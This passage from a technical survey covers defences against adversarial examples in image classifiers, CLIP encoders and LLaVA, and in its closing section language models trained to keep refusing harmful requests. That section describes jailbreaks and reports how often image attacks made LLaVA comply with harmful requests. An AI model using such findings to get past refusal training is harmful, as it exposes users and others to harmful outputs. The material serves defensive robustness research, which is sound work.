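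One plausible reason is that images so close to the boundary are mostly too hard to protect against attacks at the full budget. To protect one, the network has to push its boundary ten times as far away, which may make it misclassify ordinary images on the other side. Wang, Ye and colleagues instead say that full-strength attacks on these images add noise the network can't learn from and complicate the boundary.

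The full method also attacks two augmented copies of each image, blends them, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. Compared with plain adversarial training, this modestly improved both standard and robust accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.0 and 0.6 points. The method is a form of robust training rather than a way to repair a finished network, but the rule about weaker attacks would be easy to try in fine-tuning, where an ordinary network starts with many images close to its decision boundary.

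### A case where accuracy did not fall

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles away from the beam, and operators must align each crystal precisely. A small convolutional network helps them by classifying readings from two radiation monitors as the crystal turns. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned this network on projected gradient attacks. These attacks can add the same noise to both monitors' readings, plus a smaller amount of separate noise to each.

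| Budget (shared + separate, in standard deviations) | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 + 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 + 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 + 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.7 to 18.6 points and standard accuracy by 0.4 points. The test set has only 296 windows of readings, so the gain in standard accuracy is a single window. The largest gain in robust accuracy is 55 windows, which is hard to attribute to chance. The robust figures include every window where the attack fails to change the prediction, even if that prediction was already wrong, so they may be up to about six points higher than robust accuracy as usually defined.

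The system rescales every window to mean zero and standard deviation one, so altering one reading shifts all the others. An attack applied after this rescaling seemed to leave the original network with 9.5% robust accuracy. When Fink and colleagues checked which of the altered inputs could occur in the real system, robust accuracy was 76.7%. They then built the rescaling into the network so that the attack's gradients passed through it.

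Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacked inputs acted as extra training data, which was scarce. There were 1,689 labelled windows in total, and each gave the network up to 1,260 numbers, so the network had roughly one training example per input value. With so few examples, adversarial training may reduce overfitting enough to offset any loss of accuracy it causes, as it can in linear regression. The comparison is loose, since neighbouring readings are similar and a convolutional network reuses its weights across time.

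Scarce data can't be sufficient on its own, however, because fixed-budget fine-tuning greatly reduced accuracy on the five datasets of Ngnawé and colleagues, which are also small. Their networks had already learned general features from huge collections of images, so there may have been less overfitting to prevent. Another possibility is that the collimator budgets are small compared with the differences between the three classes, in which case theory predicts little loss with any amount of data. Training the collimator network on a half and a quarter of its data would help separate these explanations. If scarcity is the reason, the change in standard accuracy should become more favourable as the data shrinks.

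### Fine-tuning or robust training from scratch

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) make the most direct comparison in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*. They fine-tuned ordinary networks for ten epochs with a learning rate that started low, rose for a few epochs and then fell quickly. The low start is meant to preserve what the network has already learned, and the quick fall is meant to keep it from overfitting to the attacked training images. The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under a projected gradient attack, then training time.

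| Dataset and budget | Ordinary network | Robust training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.0%, 0% | 87.3%, 45.8%, 5,418 min | 88.2%, 51.7%, 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 82%, 0% | 62%, 20.5%, about 5,000 min | 68.2%, 23.3%, 486 min |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 76.0%, 0.1% | 68.0%, 45.0%, about 280 h | 69.5%, 43.0%, 32 h |

Fine-tuning still takes about a quarter of the time even if we include the roughly 750 minutes that ordinary training takes on the CIFAR datasets.

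The apparent gain in robustness on CIFAR is less certain. Networks trained robustly from scratch tend to become less robust on new images late in training, so a comparison with the finished network favours the shorter method. Wang, Ye and colleagues instead kept the best version from each run. Using the same architecture as Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned network, they found that plain adversarial training from scratch reached 87.5% standard and 54.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, under an attack with five times as many steps as Jeddi and colleagues used. This network was slightly more robust than the fine-tuned one and slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-100, training from scratch reached 60.0% standard and 31.2% robust accuracy, while fine-tuning was eight points higher on standard accuracy and eight points lower on robust accuracy. Other details differed between the two sets of experiments,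 but the results suggest that fine-tuning reaches a different point on the trade-off curve with less computation and does not improve the curve itself. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also ended up about equally robust whether adversarial training started from scratch or from an ordinary trained network.

The quality of the starting network matters more. Jeddi and colleagues also started from an ImageNet network that had been trained, without attacks, on about a billion extra images. The same 32 hours of fine-tuning gave 74.5% standard accuracy and 50.5% robust accuracy, which are 5 and 7.5 points higher than with the usual network.

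Starting from a robust network helps even more, if one is available. On aircraft at 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues' best result from the ordinary Swin network was 73.8% standard and 32.0% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning a robustly pretrained Swin network with a fixed budget gave 74.0% and 56.5%. The gradual schedule raised standard accuracy to 77.2% but lowered robust accuracy to 49.9%, so a defender who starts from robust weights has much less need for it. This approach relies on someone else having done the robust pretraining, but each fine-tuning run then took between 15 minutes and an hour on four high-end processors. Testing one network with AutoAttack took at least four hours.

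## Combining models and editing them without full retraining

Adversarial fine-tuning can take many hours, and a defender who later wants a different balance of accuracy and robustness has to train again. A defender who already has an ordinary network and a robust one for the same task can combine them instead. Defenders can also edit a trained network, either by inserting a simple operation between its layers or by calculating a small change to its weights.

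### Mixing the outputs of two networks

Let $g_i(x)$ be the probability that the ordinary network assigns to class $i$, and $h_i(x)$ the probability from the robust network. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take the weighted average

$$m_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

and predict the class with the highest value. Suppose the robust network's answer is $y$. For any other class $i$,

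$$m_y - m_i = (1-\alpha)(g_y-g_i) + \alpha(h_y-h_i) \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha) + \alpha(h_y-h_i),$$

because even an attacker with complete control of the ordinary network can't push $g_y-g_i$ below $-1$. The right-hand side is never negative if

$$h_y - h_i \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

So if the robust network's lead over every other class stays at least this large for every perturbation within the attack budget, no such perturbation can change the mix's prediction. The lead must be at least 0.25 with $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.67 with $\alpha = 0.6$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the robust network would have to assign probability 1 to its predicted class, so $\alpha$ has to be above 0.5.

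Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and an attack has made the ordinary network give "dog" a probability of 1 for a photograph of a cat. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30, the mix gives them 0.48 and 0.44, so its answer is still right. If the robust network gives them 0.55 and 0.35, "cat" leads by only 0.20, and the mix wrongly picks "dog", with 0.48 to 0.44 for "cat".

Improving the bound requires an assumption about the ordinary network. The derivation also shows why Bai and colleagues average probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so an attacker might raise one of the ordinary network's logits enough to outweigh any lead the robust network gives the correct class. Averaging probabilities also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness in their tests with two ResNet-18s.

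The bound becomes a certificate if the robust network's probabilities provably change by at most $L$ per unit of input change. The lead then shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit, and the mix keeps its answer for every change no longer than

$$r = \frac{1}{2L}\left(\text{lead} - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right).$$

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives $L = \sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ for Euclidean changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a lead of 0.65, the robust network alone is safe up to a change of length 0.20, and the mix with $\alpha = 0.8$ up to 0.13. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) shows that a defender can make up for this loss by adjusting the noise and $\alpha$ together. At a fixed standard accuracy, its mix reached much larger certified radii than a smoothed network alone. But the comparison uses the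 best settings for each radius, so no single classifier achieves the results at every radius.

The threshold that protects the mix also limits how much accuracy it can regain. If the robust network misclassifies an unaltered image with a lead of 0.25 or more, the ordinary network can't correct the mistake. Mixing therefore helps only if the robust network has large leads when it is right, even under attack, and small leads when it is wrong.

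### Reshaping the robust network's confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found this pattern in robust networks trained by many different methods. Their method exaggerates it before mixing, without changing either network's weights:

1. Replace the ordinary network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. Under attack it is usually almost certain of its wrong answers already, so this gives the attacker little.
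2. Rescale the robust network's logits to mean zero and variance one, add a constant $c$, and push small values toward zero.
3. Raise the results to a power $p$, keeping their signs, and multiply by $s$. Large leads grow and small ones shrink.
4. Convert the results to probabilities and mix them with weight $\alpha$.

After the first step, the mix gives the ordinary network's answer unless the robust network's lead over that answer is at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For CIFAR-100, the search gave $\alpha = 0.986$, so the threshold is 0.014. Although the ordinary network has a weight of only 1.4%, the mix still gives its answer in many cases because the reshaping shrinks many of the robust network's leads for wrong answers almost to zero.

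To choose the settings, the defender attacks the robust network once on 1,000 images. For each of 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, they set $\alpha$ so that a target share of the attacked images the network still classifies correctly keep a lead above the threshold. They pick the combination that leaves the fewest of the network's mistakes on unattacked images above the threshold. On one graphics processor, the attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and under three hours for ImageNet, and the search takes seconds. The defender can change the target share later without repeating the attack.

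The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, at budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5%, 0% | 93.3%, 71.1% | 95.2%, 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4%, 0% | 75.2%, 42.7% | 83.1%, 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 86.2%, 0% | 78.9%, 59.6% | 81.5%, 58.5% |

The mix recovers between a third and a half of the difference in standard accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it corrects 32% of the robust network's mistakes, which is about what one would expect. If the ordinary network is right wherever the robust one is, it must also be right on about 65% of the robust network's mistakes, and by the search's estimate half of those mistakes fall below the threshold.

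The mixes kept about 98% of the robust networks' robust accuracy, slightly below the targets of 98.5% for CIFAR and 99% for ImageNet. The search measures leads under attacks on the network before reshaping, and these are slightly weaker than the worst attacks on the final mix.

Reshaping accounts for most of the improvement. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, plain mixing gave 77.6% standard and 39.9% robust accuracy, and the full method gave 82.8% and 41.6%. Replacing the ordinary network's probabilities with a single class contributed only 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Tuning on 300 images instead of 1,000 made almost no difference, but tuning on 100 raised standard accuracy to 85.1% and lowered robust accuracy to 39.5%.

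The first step also blocks gradients, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore computed their attacks on a smooth stand-in for the mix. When the attack's gradients had to pass through the reshaping, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 43.0%, and a gradient-free search succeeded on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. When the gradients mostly bypassed the reshaping, measured robust accuracy fell to 41.8% and the search found no more such images. This is good evidence that the attack was working, though another attack might still do better.

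On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, combining an ordinary network with a TRADES network also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than training new networks with intermediate TRADES weights. A TRADES network as large as the whole mix did no better than a smaller one, but its training settings had not been adjusted for its size.

Running two networks on every input increased computation by 25% on CIFAR-10, where the robust network needed much more computation than the other, by 39% on CIFAR-100 and by 101% on ImageNet. The defender also has to store nearly twice as many parameters.

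### Averaging the weights

If the two networks have the same architecture, the defender can average their weights instead:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2.$$

The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original, an advantage over ensembles that *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out. But the average of two good networks can be useless. Consider a network with two neurons that computes

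$$v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x).$$

With $w = (1,-1)$ and $v = (1,-1)$, the network always outputs $x$. Swapping the two neurons gives $w = (-1,1)$ and $v = (-1,1)$, and the output is still $x$. The average of the two networks has only zero weights, so it always outputs zero.

Averaging works much better when the networks are close together. Let $\bar\theta = \sum_a \gamma_a\theta_a$ be the average, with mixing weights $\gamma_a$ that sum to 1, and expand each network's output around $\bar\theta$. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

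$$\Big\|f_{\bar\theta}(x) - \sum_a \gamma_a f_{\theta_a}(x)\Big\| \le M\sum_a \gamma_a\|\theta_a - \bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $M$ depends on how sharply the output curves as the weights change. *Generalist++* (2025) uses a bound of this form in its analysis of a method that trains separate learners for different goals and combines their weights. If the distances halve, the bound falls to a quarter, so for nearby networks averaging weights is almost the same as averaging outputs.

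The networks closest to each other are successive versions from a single training run. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) averaged their weights during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and gained 1.41 points of robust accuracy, or 0.73 points when the training also used extra data. Zhu and colleagues averaged robust weights with briefly fine-tuned ones, and these averages also stay close to their starting point.

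Networks fine-tuned from the same robust starting point can also be close enough to average. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) trained a network against one attack norm, then fine-tuned copies of it against other norms for ten epochs each. On CIFAR-10, the attack budgets were 8/255 per pixel, 128/255 in Euclidean length and 12 in total change. A defender can average the copies in different proportions to choose how much robustness to have against each type of attack, without training again. Longer fine-tuning generally gave better averages. For the two most different norms, networks trained against both attacks at once did better than any average. These averages trade one kind of robustness for another, so they don't show that averaging can recover standard accuracy.

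To recover standard accuracy, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trains one network with two sets of adapters, small groups of parameters, using one set for unaltered inputs and the other for attacked inputs. All other weights are shared, so the defender needs to average only the adapters. The paper reports that averaging an ordinary network with a separately trained robust one fails to recover standard accuracy. The method requires training both sets of adapters together from the start, so it cannot be applied to a finished network.

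Separately trained networks may still be usable if the defender first reorders their neurons to match. In the two-neuron example, swapping one network's neurons back makes the networks identical, so averaging them does no harm. Saukh (2024), in *Escaping Adversarial Attacks with Egyptian Mirrors*, aligned pairs of networks this way and built a defence that keeps moving along the straight lines between them. Under attacks using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, it raised accuracy by up to 8% for a small network on traffic signs and up to 33% for a larger one on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows about the movement could average the gradient over many points on the lines, which might remove much of the gain.

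### Suppressing small changes in activations

MeanSparse leaves a trained network's weights alone and adds an operation to its internal layers. If an activation $a$ is close to its usual mean $\mu$, the operation replaces it with the mean:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea resembles the thresholds in Allen-Zhu and Li's model. With a mean of 2 and a threshold $T$ of 0.1, an activation of 2.06 becomes 2, while one of 2.50 stays the same. But the protection is weak for activations whose distance from the mean is close to $T$. An attacker who raises an activation from 2.09 to 2.11 changes the output from 2 to 2.11, which is more than five times the change in the activation.

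The operation also has zero slope inside the band, so a gradient-based attack gets no information from those activations. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, reports both accuracy under the standard AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. For MeanSparse, the lowest accuracy comes from attacks that use the real operation to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

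| Adversarially trained network | Standard accuracy, without → with MeanSparse | AutoAttack, without → with | Tailored attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% → 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.27% → 93.24% | 71.07% → 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 75.13% | 42.67% → 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points of robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. Under the tailored attacks, all three networks are less robust with MeanSparse than without it. The shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.4 points could reflect the extra attacks on the MeanSparse versions, but the second network's 2.1-point shortfall is harder to explain that way. Either way, no evidence remains that MeanSparse makes these networks more robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still calls the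 first network the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives the higher figure, 75.28%, as its robust accuracy.

For comparison, the tailored attack on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list lowers the MixedNUTS result by only 0.11 points, from 41.91% to 41.80%.

### The smallest change that provably works

*Provable repair* starts from a condition that the network must satisfy, such as "every input in this region gets the label 7", and looks for the smallest change to the weights that achieves it:

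$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \text{ satisfies the condition for every } x \text{ in the region.}$$

The problem is easiest if only the last layer may change. Its outputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, and the repair doesn't affect those activations. The requirement that the score for 7 exceed the score for 1 is therefore a linear inequality in $\Delta$. If the defender measures the size of $\Delta$ by its largest absolute entry or by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

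Changing an earlier layer can also switch later neurons on or off, which makes the output nonlinear in $\Delta$. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy never changes and determines which neurons are active, while the other computes the values that pass through them. Because editing the second copy doesn't change which neurons are active, the output is linear in the change to any single layer of that copy.

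In the paper's small example, the output at one input must fall from $-0.5$ to between $-1$ and $-0.8$, and at another it must rise from $-1$ to between $-0.2$ and 0. If $\Delta_i$ is the change to the first layer's $i$th weight, these two conditions simplify to

$$0.6 \le \Delta_2 \le 1, \qquad 0.8 \le 1.5(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 \le 1.$$

Raising $\Delta_2$ to 0.6 moves the second output further in the wrong direction, to $-1.9$. Correcting it requires an increase of 1.7. Each unit of $\Delta_3$ adds 1.5 to the output and each unit of $\Delta_4$ adds 1, so the smallest total change uses $\Delta_3 = 1.13$ and leaves $\Delta_4$ at zero. Minimizing the largest single change would instead give $\Delta_3 = \Delta_4 = 0.68$.

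Repairing only one layer can require a larger change than necessary. Suppose a network computes $w_2w_1x$ with both weights equal to 1, and its output at $x = 1$ must reach 4. Changing one weight alone requires an increase of 3, but raising both weights to 2 requires a total increase of 2. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the problem to several layers. Changes in different layers are then multiplied together, so a single linear program no longer suffices.

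Robustness is a condition on a whole region of inputs rather than a single point. A ReLU network is linear in its input wherever the pattern of active neurons stays the same, so a linear condition holds throughout a region within one such piece if it holds at the region's corners. A per-pixel budget around a 784-pixel digit has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$. If the whole budget lies within one piece, the worst-case margin is $m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as for a linear classifier, so the corners don't have to be listed. Both $m$ and $w$ are linear in $\Delta$, so this condition also fits into a linear program. A realistic budget is harder to handle because it can cross an enormous number of pieces, each of which adds its own constraints.

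Even a successful proof covers only the inputs in the condition. The repairs below show the effect of this limit on the linear classifier with weights (4, 40), the ordinary fit to the two Gaussian classes with unequal features. Each repair makes the smallest total change to the weights that leaves one input with label $+1$ robust to changes of up to 0.15 per feature.

| Repaired input | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
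|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 40) | 99.8% | 69.0% |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (5.71, 40) | 99.7% | 79.4% |
| (0.05, 0.155) | (2, 40) | 99.6% | 44.7% |

The first repair also makes many other inputs robust, but the second makes the classifier much easier to attack. The input it fixes has an unusually low first feature, so the smallest repair reduces the weight on that feature, which protects most other inputs. Including every training input in the condition would prevent this, but the problem would then become robust training with hard constraints and might have no solution.

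*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) makes a related objection to repairs that limit the change to a few weights or one layer. Changing even one weight can affect the outputs for all inputs, so a small change to the weights can still change the network's behaviour substantially. The paper therefore aims for repairs whose effects stay local. Local repairs protect standard accuracy, but correcting the network's output on one image does little for other images.

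### Guarantees and nearness

The four approaches keep different things close to the starting network.

| Approach | Guarantee | What stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Output mixing | The answer can't flip while the robust network's lead stays above the threshold | Both networks' weights stay the same, but the predictions can differ from either |
| Weight averaging | Outputs near the average of the originals' outputs, if the weights are close | The weights lie on the line between the originals |
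| MeanSparse | None | Weights stay the same, and standard accuracy changes by less than 0.1 points in the three tests |
| One-layer repair | The stated condition holds on the stated inputs | The weights change as little as possible within that layer, but predictions elsewhere may change |

Output mixing has the best evidence of a useful trade-off, although its predictions are not especially close to the ordinary network's. Judging by their error rates, MixedNUTS and the ordinary network disagree on between 8% and 26% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Output mixing also requires a robust network that has already been trained, as did the robust averages and all three MeanSparse networks. Of the four methods, only repair can start from the ordinary network alone, but its proof covers only a few chosen inputs. Extending that proof to the whole attack budget around every new image would take far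 more than one linear program.

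## Pretrained image-text and language models

The models discussed so far each had one task, so accuracy on one test set could measure what the defender gave up. One test set is not enough for a pretrained model with many uses. CLIP, for example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors called *embeddings*. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs so that matching images and texts would get similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Other systems build on the image encoder. LLaVA, for instance, passes the encoder's output to a language model that answers questions about images.

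The defender now has one accuracy constraint for each task $k$:

$$SR_k(\theta) \le SR_k(\hat\theta) + \tau \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Defenders cannot check accuracy on every task, because other people will use the encoder for tasks the defender has never seen. Checking only one task can hide a large loss on others. TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images, using their class labels. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that TeCoA with a budget of 2/255 raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

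### Holding the embedding in place

TeCoA's loss depends only on how similar an image is to the phrases for ImageNet's classes, so fine-tuning can distort anything those phrases don't distinguish. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so the loss doesn't depend on the length of the image embedding, which LLaVA's language model does use.

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. Let $\phi_0$ be the original image encoder and $\phi$ the one being fine-tuned. FARE minimizes

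$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The attack alters the image to move its embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image, and the weight update reduces that distance. Since the attack is also allowed to leave the image unchanged ($\delta = 0$), the same loss limits how far the embedding of an unaltered image can move from its original value.

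This protects tasks that the defender never listed. For any text with embedding $\psi$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi)\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}.$$

The inequality holds for any two image embeddings, so $\phi(x+\delta)$ can replace $\phi(x)$. If no attack can move the embedding by more than 5% of its original length, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, and a class that led by more than 0.2 stays ahead. FARE also preserves the original encoder's mistakes. If FARE's loss reached zero, standard and robust accuracy on every task would both equal the original encoder's standard accuracy.

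In practice the loss stays well above zero. The table gives accuracy for a large CLIP encoder, with attacks of 4/255.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
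| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is better on ImageNet, whose labels it used. On the other datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 has slightly higher standard accuracy than TeCoA trained at 2/255, and its robust accuracy is 5 points higher. Without PCAM, that lead falls to 3 points. PCAM is a medical dataset with two classes, where an encoder can score about 50% under any attack by always giving the same answer.

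The averages also hide very uneven losses. FARE at 4/255 raised accuracy on Caltech's everyday objects from 83.3% to 84.7%, but on satellite images it lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA's scores on unaltered images vary in the same way when one of these encoders replaces its original one and nothing else changes:

| Task | Original CLIP | FARE (2/255) | FARE (4/255) | TeCoA (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
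| Captions (COCO, CIDEr score) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 | 88.3 |
| Questions about images (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE, F1 score) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |
| Science questions (SQA-I) | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 59.9 |

With FARE at 4/255, LLaVA loses a quarter of its score on reading text but only 3% on science questions. Reading probably depends more on fine detail, which small attacks can also exploit. Under a 4/255 attack, FARE raises the caption score from 3.1 to 40.9 and accuracy on VQAv2 from 0% to 30.5%. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

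### Encoder defences from 2026

CARE, the method introduced in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), trains a TeCoA-style and a FARE-style encoder side by side, pulls each toward the other's output on unaltered images, and keeps a running average of their weights. At 4/255 it beats both TeCoA and FARE on all four measures in the first table, with 78.1% standard and 47.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and 62.2% and 34.5% on the other datasets. Its standard accuracy on the other datasets is still 11 points below the original model's. The advantage is less consistent in LLaVA, where CARE scores 4 points higher than FARE on VQAv2 under attack but 2 points lower without one.

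Changing the training data also helps. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from the web. They continued CLIP's original training, which matches images to their captions, but with attacked images. They tested a smaller CLIP encoder on 14 datasets, using AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
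|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| Web captions | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Web captions, embedding penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Web captions, embedding and prediction penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The embedding penalty penalizes large shifts in the embeddings of attacked images, much as FARE does. Adding it raised standard accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness unchanged, which suggests that the web-caption version had been losing accuracy without gaining robustness. FARE keeps the most standard accuracy but is much less robust, so the choice between it and the methods in the last two rows depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

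When a defender needs CLIP for only one task, raising the perturbation budget gradually during training helps as much as it did for Swin. On aircraft classification at 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues got 69.8% standard accuracy with the gradual increase, compared with 5.0% without it.

Other papers also extend FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports small gains over FARE in LLaVA at 8/255, of 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on questions. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies the FARE objective to the encoders of world models, which predict how an environment will change.

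Some other results from 2026 are probably weaker than they look. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. Even a stronger standard test can expose a weak defence. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, the TGA-ZSR method kept 37.9% accuracy under a projected gradient attack but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. The version that Nguyen and colleagues retrained with a larger budget did not collapse, so the failure may depend on training details.

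Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, argue that the robustness of a fine-tuned CLIP encoder comes mostly from its first layers, while changes to the deeper layers reduce accuracy on new tasks. Their defence keeps CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the image slightly and adds a fixed signal to the first layer. On 16 datasets, they report 67.0% standard accuracy, against 69.8% for the original, and 57.2% robust accuracy at 4/255. This would be by far the best trade-off here, but the attacks were probably too weak to establish either the defence's robustness or the finding about layers. In the same tests, FARE's accuracy fell about 3 points under attack, from 56.2% to 52.8%, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues measured a drop of 29 points on a similar set of tasks. TeCoA's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points when the attack budget quadrupled.

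In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (February 2026) propose a defence meant to add robustness without reducing accuracy. It combines two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third that the defender trains on their own unaltered data. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the more confident ones get more weight. The tests used small image encoders without a text component. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average standard accuracy on house numbers rose from 66.4% to 94.6%, and accuracy under attack rose from 13.1% to 87.0%. On CIFAR-10 itself, standard accuracy barely changed (93.3% to 93.6%), and accuracy under attack rose from 22.4% to 78.3%.

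The extra standard accuracy seems to come from the third encoder. In a test on animal photographs, removing it lowered standard accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, just below the undefended encoder's 85.0%. The robust accuracy figures are for attacks transferred from the public encoder, not attacks on the combined system. Weighting by confidence could be a weakness against an attacker who knows the whole system. If the third encoder gave a wrong answer 100% confidence and both robust encoders gave the right answer 70%, the wrong answer would get 64% of the weight. Bai and colleagues used fixed mixing weights, which rule this out.

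### Training a language model to keep refusing

A robust image encoder protects LLaVA only against altered images. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when it used the original encoder and 13 when it used the robust encoder, FARE. An image attack with a budget of 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE, although Schlarmann and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed more often. Getting LLaVA to refuse the requests it complies with even without an attack means changing the language model.

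Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. A robust model refuses a harmful request however it is phrased. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so it can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Researchers instead perturb the vectors inside the model during training. *Continuous adversarial training* perturbs the embeddings of the input tokens, and *latent adversarial training* perturbs the activations of a later layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares perturbing the embeddings of a Llama 2 model with perturbing its fourth layer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied latent adversarial training to models with up to 7 billion parameters, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves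 Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) used perturbations that push the model toward particular harmful answers.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use an objective that combines the attack with a second loss for ordinary behaviour. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, $r$ a refusal, and $\theta_0$ the original model's parameters:

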